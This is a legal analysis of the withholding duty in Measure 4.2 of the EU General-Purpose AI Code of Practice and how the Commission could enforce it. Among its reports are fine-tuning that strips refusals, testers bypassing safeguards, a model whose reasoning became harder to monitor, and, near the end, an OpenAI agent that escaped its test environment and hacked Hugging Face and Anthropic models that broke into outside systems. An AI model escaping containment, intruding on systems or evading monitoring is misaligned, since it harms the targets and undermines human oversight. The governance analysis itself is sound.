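Measure 4.2 has no exemption for openly released models. Their providers face a harder test before release because Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning (further training, which can remove a model's refusals), taking into account how the model is distributed. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a company that wants to publish the weights of a dangerous model can hardly rely on the model's trained refusals to show that the risk is acceptable.

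The final text weakened two duties from the March draft. The draft would have required a company that found a risk acceptable to consider whether to reduce it further. Measure 4.2 omits this duty, and Commitment 5 requires only the safeguards needed to make the risks acceptable. The draft would also have required companies to "use best efforts" to release models in stages, which the final text includes only as an example in a list of possible safeguards.

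### What the company has to show the AI Office

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must contain a "detailed justification" of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Both requirements were already in the March draft. The Chairs added a requirement to describe how the company made its decision, including whether outsiders such as governments informed it, and whether and how independent evaluators did. If the evaluators advised against a release and the company went ahead, an honest description would have to reveal this.

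The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may not redact it unless national security laws require this. Measure 7.7 allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report "without delay". The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the test results, the description of the safeguards and the reports of outside evaluators.

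For up to three weeks after a launch, the AI Office may therefore have the company's argument without the evidence for it. That is a long time for a model that millions of people can use. Even so, the Chairs were right to require the argument first. Because the company has to explain in writing at the outset why the risk is acceptable, it cannot work out its reasons after seeing how the launch goes.

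Under Measure 7.6, a company updates its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for finding the risk acceptable. This could be a serious incident, a near miss, a new use of the model, or a better testing method that casts doubt on the old results. The company must then also repeat the full assessment, including the decision under Measure 4.2. If the update is needed because the company itself is changing the model, for instance by giving it access to new tools, the company must finish both the update and the assessment before the change reaches users.

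In other cases a company has a "reasonable amount of time", and it could try to rely on its old finding while it works on the new one. The duty to act on foreseeable problems limits this, because a company with strong grounds for doubt can often foresee the result of the new assessment.

The Chairs also restored a regular check they had removed in March. For its most capable models on the market, a company sends an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The second exception is generous to companies that release models quickly, since the older model may stay in use long after its successor arrives.

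As in the drafts since December, a company needs no Model Report for a model that never reaches the market. It must still keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request.

### One launch under four texts

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in three weeks. One of the biological weapons tiers in its Framework covers models that can guide a person with basic laboratory training through most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. Under the Framework, the company will not release a model at that tier without effective safeguards. In the last round of tests, the model reaches the tier. The company has trained it to refuse such requests and filters its answers, but the testers get past both safeguards in two days.

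Under the European Commission's first draft, the company's own condition for not deploying the model is met. The company reports the model's risks, with and without safeguards, to the AI Office before deciding whether to deploy. It must also alert the Office if it has "strong reason to believe" that a substantial systemic risk might materialise. It can then repair the safeguards or, if its Framework provides for this, write a cost-benefit analysis in which the gains for vaccine research outweigh the danger. After its own staff or an outsider reviews the analysis, it can launch on schedule with the same weak filter.

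The second draft no longer lets the company justify proceeding by weighing benefits against risks. The safeguards cannot keep the risk below an unacceptable level, so the company has to follow the stopping condition in its Framework. The process depends on that condition being clearly written. To restart, the company must improve the safeguards and show that they work. The European Commission's December text also calls for an outside assessment unless the company can show that its model adds no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, which would be difficult with a new ability of this kind. The company may reject the assessor's conclusions if it records the disagreement in the Model Report, which the AI Office receives on launch day.

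Under the March draft, the company would have had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level whatever its Framework said about stopping. It would probably also have broken an earlier promise. Measure II.2.2 required procedures during development for spotting changes in risk that "warrant pausing development", and required safeguards to be ready before the model reached a tier that needed them. A company that discovers three weeks before launch that its filter doesn't work has almost certainly missed a milestone. The AI Office might also have known of the danger from the early report on expected tiers.

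Under the final text, the company cannot find the risk acceptable, so it may not launch. It has to improve the safeguards until they hold up against determined attackers, then assess the model again. It can reuse the parts of the assessment that are still valid, but it has to test the new safeguards. According to the appendix in Zacherl's edition, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most risks and testing methods, so the company will miss its launch date unless it has an unusually good reason to test faster.

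The ban on proceeding with development is best read as covering only work that would make the model more capable or more dangerous. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably is also development, but the Chairs cannot have meant to forbid it, since the same measure requires the company to add safeguards.

The company's own scientists may also want to keep using the model. The company would have to find the risk of that use acceptable, which is possible if few people have access and security is tight. The glossary makes this easier by letting "model" refer to a particular version where the context requires it. But in risk assessment the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. The company therefore can't show that the risk is acceptable by testing only the version with the best filter.

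The provider still has a few ways to launch on time. It could supply the model only to vetted laboratories, if it can show that this makes the risk acceptable. It could remove the dangerous knowledge from the public version, though it would have to test whether the removal worked. Or it could rewrite its Framework to accept models at this tier with weaker safeguards.

As in the earlier drafts, nothing in Commitment 4 expressly forbids the rewrite or lets the AI Office veto it. The company would have to justify its new criteria and explain in a changelog how and why it changed the old ones. Measure 1.1 also requires a company to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. If that applies to updates, which the text leaves unclear, the company has one week left to make the change. A limit that a company raised because a model had just crossed it would also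 be hard to defend as "appropriate".

### How the provision changed

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The company's own written conditions, judged after safeguards | Safeguards too weak to keep risk below an unacceptable level, or to mitigate lower risk appropriately | The company deems the risk unacceptable | The company has not found the risk acceptable, or can foresee that it soon will not |
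| **Who sets the standard** | The company | The company, following any AI Office guidance | The company, in line with endorsed best practice or AI Office guidance | The company, with "appropriate" criteria that it justifies |
| **Verb of obligation** | "will detail" conditions | "commit to detailing" conditions | "shall take appropriate steps" | "will only proceed" if |
| **Acts named** | Not proceeding, removal from deployment, deletion | Not proceeding, de-deploying, falling back on another model | Not making available, restricting, withdrawing, recalling, or otherwise addressing the risk | Not making available, restricting, withdrawing or recalling, "as necessary" |
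| **Stages covered** | Development, deployment, existing models | Development and deployment, with a process for de-deploying | Development, first or ongoing supply, use | Development, supply, use |
| **Outside input** | State when outsiders have input or must authorise | Disclose whether there is any; none required | Disclose any; none required | Disclose whether and how, in the Framework and for each released model |

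The duty to stop grew stronger with every version, but the rules on where a company sets its limit became looser after the December draft. The March draft dropped the common scale, and the July text dropped the unacceptable tier and the duty to align with endorsed best practice. A company that wants to avoid withholding a model now has little discretion when it decides whether to proceed, but more when it writes its criteria.

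On balance, the provision became stronger. The loss of the unacceptable tier matters less than it might seem, because a company that wanted to get round the tier under the December or March draft had roughly as much freedom as it has now. Such a company must now explain to the AI Office, for every model it releases, why the risk is acceptable and how it decided that. The change is worse for outsiders, who will find these justifications harder to compare than companies' unacceptable tiers would have been.

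The loss of the withdrawal plan is a more practical weakness. It matters little in the hypothetical launch, where the model has no users yet, but it would matter a great deal if the testers had broken the filter six months after release.

The Chairs explained almost none of this. Their second and third drafts included notes on what they had changed and why, but the final text has no such note under Commitment 4. In a statement that Zacherl published with the text, they wrote that the safety chapter had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", without naming the clauses concerned. One constraint was probably that a code can only spell out duties already in the AI Act. This could explain why the Chairs did not set their own limits or give the AI Office a say in each release, though they did not say so.

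They recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They also asked the AI Office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. This guidance could specify what counts as an acceptable risk, which Commitment 4 leaves to each company.

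## How far the final text binds a company in law

A signatory that releases a model without finding its risks acceptable has broken its promise in Measure 4.2. The AI Act contains no penalty for breaking the Code itself. The European Commission could punish the release only if it also infringed the Act, above all the duty in Article 55 to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. That duty applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code.

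A provider can use the Code to show that it has met the duty in Article 55. But the text in Zacherl's edition includes the warning that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company could therefore follow every measure and still infringe Article 55, for example because its acceptance criteria were far too lax. The Act also allows providers to comply by other adequate means, so a company that broke a measure could argue that it had still met Article 55.

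A company that released a model after finding that its risk was still too high would struggle to make that argument, because it would have to show that it had mitigated that risk. Its best defence would be to read "mitigate" narrowly, so that installing the best available safeguards is enough. It could also argue that a voluntary code may ask for more than the legal minimum. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point, and until it does, the Commission's view of the Code matters most.

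### What a company gains by signing

The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 (Article 56(6), quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025). If the AI Office had found this Code inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules instead. On 1 August 2025, the day before the obligations began to apply, the Commission published an opinion that the Code met the requirements, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Board separately found the Code adequate, according to a copy of the Commission's page at ciplawyer.cn (2025), but neither assessment made it compulsory.

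The Code does not give signatories a legal presumption that they comply with the AI Act, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says it does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reserve that presumption for companies that comply with harmonised standards. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, agrees and adds that nobody had yet requested such standards for general-purpose AI models.

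The benefits of signing are more practical. For signatories, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. Other providers must report their own measures and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and access to their models. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the obligations the chapter covers.

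Signing can also reduce a fine, because the Commission may treat commitments that a company has "implemented in line with" the Code as a mitigating factor. A company that broke Measure 4.2 would have little basis for claiming a reduction for that measure, though it might claim one for measures it had kept.

The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Officials will therefore first check whether a signatory has followed Measure 4.2, though they would have to prove that it infringed Article 55 to fine it for the release itself.

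### From a bad release to a recall

Suppose a signatory's Framework rules out releasing a model that can break into hospital networks unless its safeguards hold up against expert testers. The safeguards fail, but the company releases the model anyway. In its Model Report, the company will probably call the failed test unrepresentative and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than admit that it broke its Framework.

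The Commission can begin by requesting information under Article 91, including the documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. According to *Article 91*, the European Commission's online copy and summary of the article, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent. A formal request is useful even if the AI Office already has the Model Report, because the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

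Under Article 92, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board. It may do so if the company's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. In the hospital example, the experts could repeat the test the company dismissed.

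Article 93 contains the strongest powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement mitigation measures, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- limit the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

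The first point covers only duties such as documentation, copyright policy and appointing an EU representative, not those in Article 55. To enforce Article 55's duty to mitigate, the Commission therefore has to either evaluate the model and request safeguards, or go straight to a restriction, withdrawal or recall.

Oddly, recall is the harshest measure, but a recall request under Article 93(1)(c) need only be necessary and appropriate, while a request for better safeguards requires an evaluation and a serious concern. A company could argue that a court should apply the stricter test to recalls too. It could also cite a recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, that describes withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing "the obligations", and argue that the Commission must therefore show an infringement first. The wording of Article 93 does not require this. But a recall can damage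 many businesses, so the Commission would be wise to evaluate the model first and explain why new safeguards would not be enough.

The Commission can also settle a case without ordering anything. If a company offers during the structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may close the case with a decision that makes the offer legally binding, although the same promise in the Code would not be.

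### Article 93 and Measure 4.2 compared

Measure 4.2 and Article 93(1)(c) both cover restricting the making available of a model, withdrawing it and recalling it, in the same order and nearly the same words. The Chairs added a fourth act to Measure 4.2, not making the model available at all, which has no equivalent in Article 93. But for AI systems, the Act lets national authorities "prohibit or restrict" supply, which suggests that legislators knew how to provide for a ban and did not give the Commission one for models. The Commission could argue that restricting supply includes blocking it entirely. Even so, the power fits a model already on the market much better than one about to be launched.

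The Code and the Act also put the burden of proof on different parties. Measure 4.2 of the Code requires the company to find the risk acceptable before it proceeds, while Article 93 of the Act requires the Commission to justify its request. The Code is therefore stricter for a company that applies it honestly, because doubt about the risk is a reason not to release the model, whereas under the Act it is a reason to leave the model on sale.

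In the Code, "necessary" and "appropriate" describe how much a company must do, while in the Act they limit when the Commission may step in. A company that reads the words narrowly in Measure 4.2 would probably want to read them strictly in Article 93. But the Commission does not have to accept the company's view of what was necessary or use its criteria. It can still request a recall if the company has set its limit so high that no model could reach it.

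### Fines and timing

A "request" under Article 93 is close to an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. It can also fine a provider for infringing the Act, for failing to answer a request for information properly, or for refusing access for an evaluation. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

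These are upper limits. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the company and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In the hospital example, the failed test would be important evidence that the company acted at least negligently.

Enforcement could still come too late to prevent harm. The AI Office may have to wait 15 business days after launch for the full Model Report. Its experts might then need 20 business days to test the model, the period that the Code describes as appropriate for most company tests. If the company then had ten business days to respond to a proposed recall, the total would be nine weeks. Requesting information and writing the decision would take more time. In urgent cases, however, the authorities can shorten or skip the company's chance to respond under EU product-safety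 law, whose procedural rights also protect these providers.

The Commission could not use any of these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations began to apply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories that did not fully implement the Code immediately would be treated during that year as acting in good faith. Under its guidelines, however, the Commission can fine providers "who are not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. A company that released a dangerous model in March 2026 and was still selling it in August therefore has no safe harbour.

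The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, did not postpone this start. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported on 2 August that the rules had become enforceable that day. The package mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. As proposed, it also gave the AI Office central oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models, according to an outline on the European Commission's AI Act service desk. Neither change alters the duty in Article 55 or the power to request a recall. Central oversight could help in practice, because the Act defines withdrawal and recall for systems, which include chatbots.

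Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the main stage of training) as the same model, and it applies the later deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Together, these passages may let a company keep improving a model from early 2025 and still claim the extra time, even if the newest version is far more capable.

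### The company's discretion and its limits

Because a company writes its own criteria, how easily the Commission can challenge a release depends on what those criteria say. If the company crosses a clear limit it set, the Commission can cite the company's own document. If the company set the limit too high, the Commission has to show that the limit was inadequate, which is much harder while experts disagree about what counts as acceptable.

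Lawyers noticed that the final text leaves much open. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that it contained less detail on companies' risk frameworks and more general principles, leaving "a lack of clarity". Latham & Watkins, another firm, found that unanswered questions gave providers some leeway. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) similarly criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working system. The paper also lists unacceptable-risk thresholds among those requirements, although the Chairs had dropped them from the final text.

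The Code limits this freedom. A company has to justify its criteria in the Framework and each release in the Model Report. Under a recital in Zacherl's edition, appropriate measures will often have to meet "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company must also be able to explain to the AI Office, on request, why it chose a particular method, and saying that it found its own approach sufficient is not enough. The AI Office can compare the explanation with those of other signatories, whose unredacted reports it also receives.

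Signatories also agree to a "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation", so if a word has two possible meanings, the one that better reduces the risk should prevail. Another recital refers to the precautionary principle, particularly where the science does not yet allow a full assessment. Both recitals would weigh against a company that relied on "as necessary" to keep selling a model while it looked for a fix.

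The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU's Publications Office issued on 28 October 2026, gives an idea of how lawyers might apply this rule, although it deals with Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It interprets that commitment by its wording, context and purpose, and takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. Applied to Measure 4.2, *effet utile* would count against any reading that let a company carry on as before. But proportionality would help a company that restricted a model to vetted users when full withdrawal was not needed.

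The AI Office's power is limited because it does not approve models before launch, but it can still learn of a problem early. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold, and the Commission expects providers to estimate this before the main training run. A signatory must then confirm its Framework within four weeks of the notification and give the AI Office access to it within five business days. Officials could therefore see a suspiciously high limit in the Framework months before launch and object to it informally. The company could ignore them, but it would know that they might request a recall later.

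The credibility of that threat depends on how well the AI Office can test the most advanced models. In their statement on the final text, the Chairs wrote that the office's staff were exceptional but "not many", and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. With too few experts, the Commission would often have to rely on evidence from the company it was investigating.

### Development and internal use

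Under Measure 4.2, a company promises not to proceed with developing or using a model unless the risks are acceptable. It is less clear whether the AI Act applies at these early stages. If it imposes no legal duty then, a company cannot be sanctioned for breaking this part of the promise.

There are good arguments that the duty begins during training. Article 55 mentions development. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle and expects the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously from then on.

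But Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, takes this to exclude the whole training process, including pre-training and later improvements. Recital 97 also states that providers' obligations should apply once they have placed a model on the market.

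The provisions are easiest to reconcile if the duty covers development but applies only once a company places the model on the EU market. On this reading, the company must then be able to show that it managed the risks during development as well. If it never places the model on the market, the Act does not govern the training. The Commission could use reckless training as evidence against a company after the launch, but it could not stop a training run. This is a plausible compromise, though it offers no protection against a model that escapes or is stolen before release.

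Internal use is harder to classify. Companies often use a model themselves before releasing it, and OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, calls the question open but finds more support for the view that the Act covers such use. His best argument starts from Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into an AI system and put that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", and a model usually has to be part of such a system, with tools and permissions, to be useful inside a company.

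Pistillo adds that excluding internal models would be strange, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable models. He also rejects a broad exemption for research. Article 2(6) exempts only models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, and a model meant to become a product has another purpose.

The words "in the Union" are the main difficulty. Many of the most advanced developers are American, and a model that only their staff in California use is not obviously in use in the EU. Pistillo points to another clause that covers AI systems whose output reaches the EU. That clause also concerns systems rather than models, so the argument still depends on a recital to extend it to models. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot create duties on their own.

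The European Commission's guidelines offer a more direct route. They give several examples of placing a model on the market, including using it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Suppose a company keeps its strongest model private but uses it to write most of the code for a chatbot that it sells in Europe. The private model is arguably essential to that product, wherever the engineers work. If the company uses the model only for experiments, the argument is much weaker.

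The Commission has a reasonable case for supervising some private models, but no court has tested it. Recital 97 gives the Commission some support by stating that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A company could reply that "relevant" leaves open which obligations those are.

In practice, the AI Office also might not know what to ask about without a Model Report. Even if the Act applies, none of the three actions in Article 93(1)(c) clearly covers ending a company's own use of its model. The Commission would have to request mitigation measures instead, after an evaluation.

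### Recalling a model with open weights

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they have systemic risk. The duty to mitigate that risk applies in full to open models, so the Commission can request their withdrawal or recall as it can for any other model.

A company can still withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. It can take down its download page, switch off its own service and ask hosting sites to remove their copies. It can also announce that the model is unsafe, which may persuade responsible businesses to switch to another. But none of this is a recall as the Act defines it for AI systems, because downloaded copies keep working.

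Changing the licence would not help much either. The European Commission accepts that an open-source licence may contain proportionate terms against dangerous uses. Such terms could give a company grounds to act against a business that breaks them, but criminals will ignore them. Some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, also grant irrevocable rights, so the company could not simply cancel the permission it gave.

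If the Commission requested a full recall, the company could show that it had done everything possible, and a fine for not recovering copies beyond its reach would be hard to defend. The Commission would have a better case over the original release, because if the company judged the risk acceptable without accounting for copies it could never recover, it may have infringed Article 55 on the day of the release, whatever it does afterwards.

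Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original training computation normally becomes the provider of the modified version, and the Commission can then direct a request to that company. Few modifications are that large. Someone who removes a model's refusals with a little extra training stays far below the threshold, so the Commission could not use Article 93 against that person.

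Withdrawing an open model can reduce what the company has to do under the Code. The glossary in Zacherl's edition defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market". A company that has taken down its download page could argue that it no longer has to watch for misuse, even if thousands of copies are still running. Under the December draft, providers of open-source models would have continued monitoring after retirement. The European Commission could answer that a model's lifecycle includes its use, so the duty under Article 55 continues for as long as people are using the copies.

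## From signature to enforcement (August 2025 to December 2026)

On 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission named the first 26 companies to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). The Commission's September 2026 list has 21 full signatories, including all six of these companies and Anthropic. It lists xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety chapter.

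The totals overstate how many companies the withholding provision affects. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk may still sign the safety chapter, but must then specify which of its other models the chapter will cover. xAI signed only the safety chapter, but that chapter contains the whole withholding provision, so xAI made the same promise not to proceed as the full signatories. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported its decision on 31 July. xAI's statement, quoted in The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, said that it "supports AI safety". The company objected to other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation, and to the copyright rules in particular.

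### What refusal means

Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He did not single out the withholding provision. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, was blunter than the Code. Under it, Meta would not release a model it judged to pose a high risk, and would stop developing one whose risk was critical.

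Because Meta did not sign the Code, it has made no commitment to the AI Office under Measure 4.2, though it must still mitigate systemic risks. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the Code still informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives that non-signatories choose. Officials could therefore ask Meta how it decides that a risk is acceptable and compare its answer with Measure 4.1. But if Meta released a model that failed Meta's own test, the Commission could not cite a broken commitment under the Code and would have to base its case on the word "mitigate" alone.

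Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list either. Like Meta, these Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models. The decision before release matters most for such models, and most of the large developers that publish weights have not promised the AI Office anything about that decision, though Mistral AI has.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The prospect of less scrutiny and smaller fines gives companies a reason to sign but hardly forces them to, and Meta's refusal is evidence that a large American company could decline.

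### Stopping rules in the companies' own policies

A signatory gives its Framework to the AI Office, but the Code requires it to publish only a summary, and only where necessary for dealing with systemic risks. The safety policies that companies publish voluntarily are therefore the best public evidence of how they would carry out Measure 4.2, though these policies may differ from the Frameworks that the AI Office sees.

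The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two tiers, High and Critical, for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High tier needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical tier also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model at the Critical tier until it had specified those safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision.

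The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, the developers write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body has found the safety case adequate. This is close to Measure 4.2 because Google withholds the model until the finding is favourable.

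Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has the broadest stopping clause of the three. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist. Its executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deployment. The clause is clear, but outsiders can't easily test it because it depends on what the executives consider sufficient.

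None of these policies gives an outsider the final say, and the Code doesn't require them to. They differ more in which risks they cover. The Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, and Microsoft's document doesn't include it either. Google added a level for harmful manipulation two months after the Code appeared. Unless OpenAI and Microsoft told the AI Office more than these documents contain, they fell short of Measure 4.1. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an outline of how its safety work fits the Code.

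OpenAI's policy also allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical tier without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Measure 4.2 has no such exception. A company could try to write one into its acceptance criteria by arguing that a second dangerous model adds little danger once the first is available, but it would then have to convince the AI Office that the criteria still ensure an acceptable risk.

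### Anthropic's weaker promise to stop

Anthropic loosened its stopping rule in February 2026, seven months after it signed the Code. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required specific safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold. If Anthropic could not provide them or an adequate substitute, it would replace the model with a weaker one, and if it could not secure the weights against theft, it would delete them. Early drafts of the Code had included both measures, deletion in November 2024 and switching to another model in December, before the Chairs dropped them.

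Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves much of the old stopping rule into the second group. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, Anthropic promised more transparency, including regular public reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

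This argument has some merit, because if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the most dangerous models will still appear, and the careful developer will have less influence on how others build them. But the argument is about the overall risk from AI, whereas Measure 4.2 is about the risk from one company's model. If that model can help someone make a pathogen, it is just as dangerous when the company is behind a competitor.

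Anthropic's promise under the Code therefore remains stricter than its published February policy, because it allows Anthropic to proceed only if it has found the risk acceptable, whether it is ahead of its competitors or behind them. A company may keep one document for the public and another for the AI Office, so the policy does not itself break the Code. Anthropic would breach the Code if it relied on its competitors' behaviour to go ahead with a model whose risk it had not found acceptable. If the policy also serves as its Framework for the Code, Anthropic had to record the change and its reasons in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version.

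### Claude Mythos Preview and other release decisions

Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic held back a model anyway. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, to find and repair flaws in their software. Internal tests had indicated that the model could find exploitable bugs at scale, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Anthropic cited these abilities as its reason, not a duty under the Code. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy either.

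The best-known case of a signatory limiting a model is therefore not evidence that the withholding provision worked, though it is the kind of act the provision describes. Under the Code, a limited release can count as withholding or as a safeguard. A company has good reason to call it a safeguard, because it can then present the decision as a successful launch.

The restriction also meant that every organisation outside the programme had to wait for the model's benefits. In July, Anthropic's representative told the European Parliament that the participating organisations had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the programme's first month, according to IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals. He also expected competitors to have models with similar abilities within months, so the restriction could give defenders only a little extra time.

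European authorities were among those waiting for access to Mythos. In May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the model, The Decoder reported, while OpenAI had offered access to its own new cyber model unprompted. A Commission spokesperson said the talks with Anthropic had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access, according to KFGO, a US radio station. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The Commission said it would make sure to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August (IAPP).

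A provider that keeps a model from the public can thus also keep it from the people who are supposed to check its judgement. Under the Code, this depends on whether the limited release reaches the EU. If even a few European companies receive the model commercially, Anthropic has placed it on the market and owes the AI Office a Model Report, but it may owe none if all the customers are elsewhere. GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk have focused on ordinary public release and covered "trusted access programs" of this kind less consistently. It recommended that providers assess these programmes too, which is sensible because trusted users often get a version with fewer restrictions.

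By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting in the system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that monitoring was less reliable. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes this decision and how OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, as the main safeguard. OpenAI added that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

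Whether this was compatible with Measure 4.2 depends on the justification in the Model Report, which is not public. Weaker monitoring does not make a risk unacceptable if other safeguards are sufficient, but it does make the company's evidence less certain, and the Code requires a larger safety margin when evidence is uncertain. OpenAI also promised to tolerate no *further* loss, but it announced this limit only after its model had already reached it. Martino Lena complains more broadly that providers present such choices as technical results, although a different company could reasonably have chosen otherwise.

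### The incidents of summer 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, just after two signatories disclosed serious failures. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo (2026), for Reuters).

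According to Fortune (2026), the Commission's statement on the new powers listed threats to fundamental rights as a systemic risk, alongside the four risks that are mandatory under the Code. This list is closer than the Code's to what the legislators and civil society groups had wanted in March 2025. The Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, whereas the Chairs had supported a safety unit of 100.

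The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. He reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

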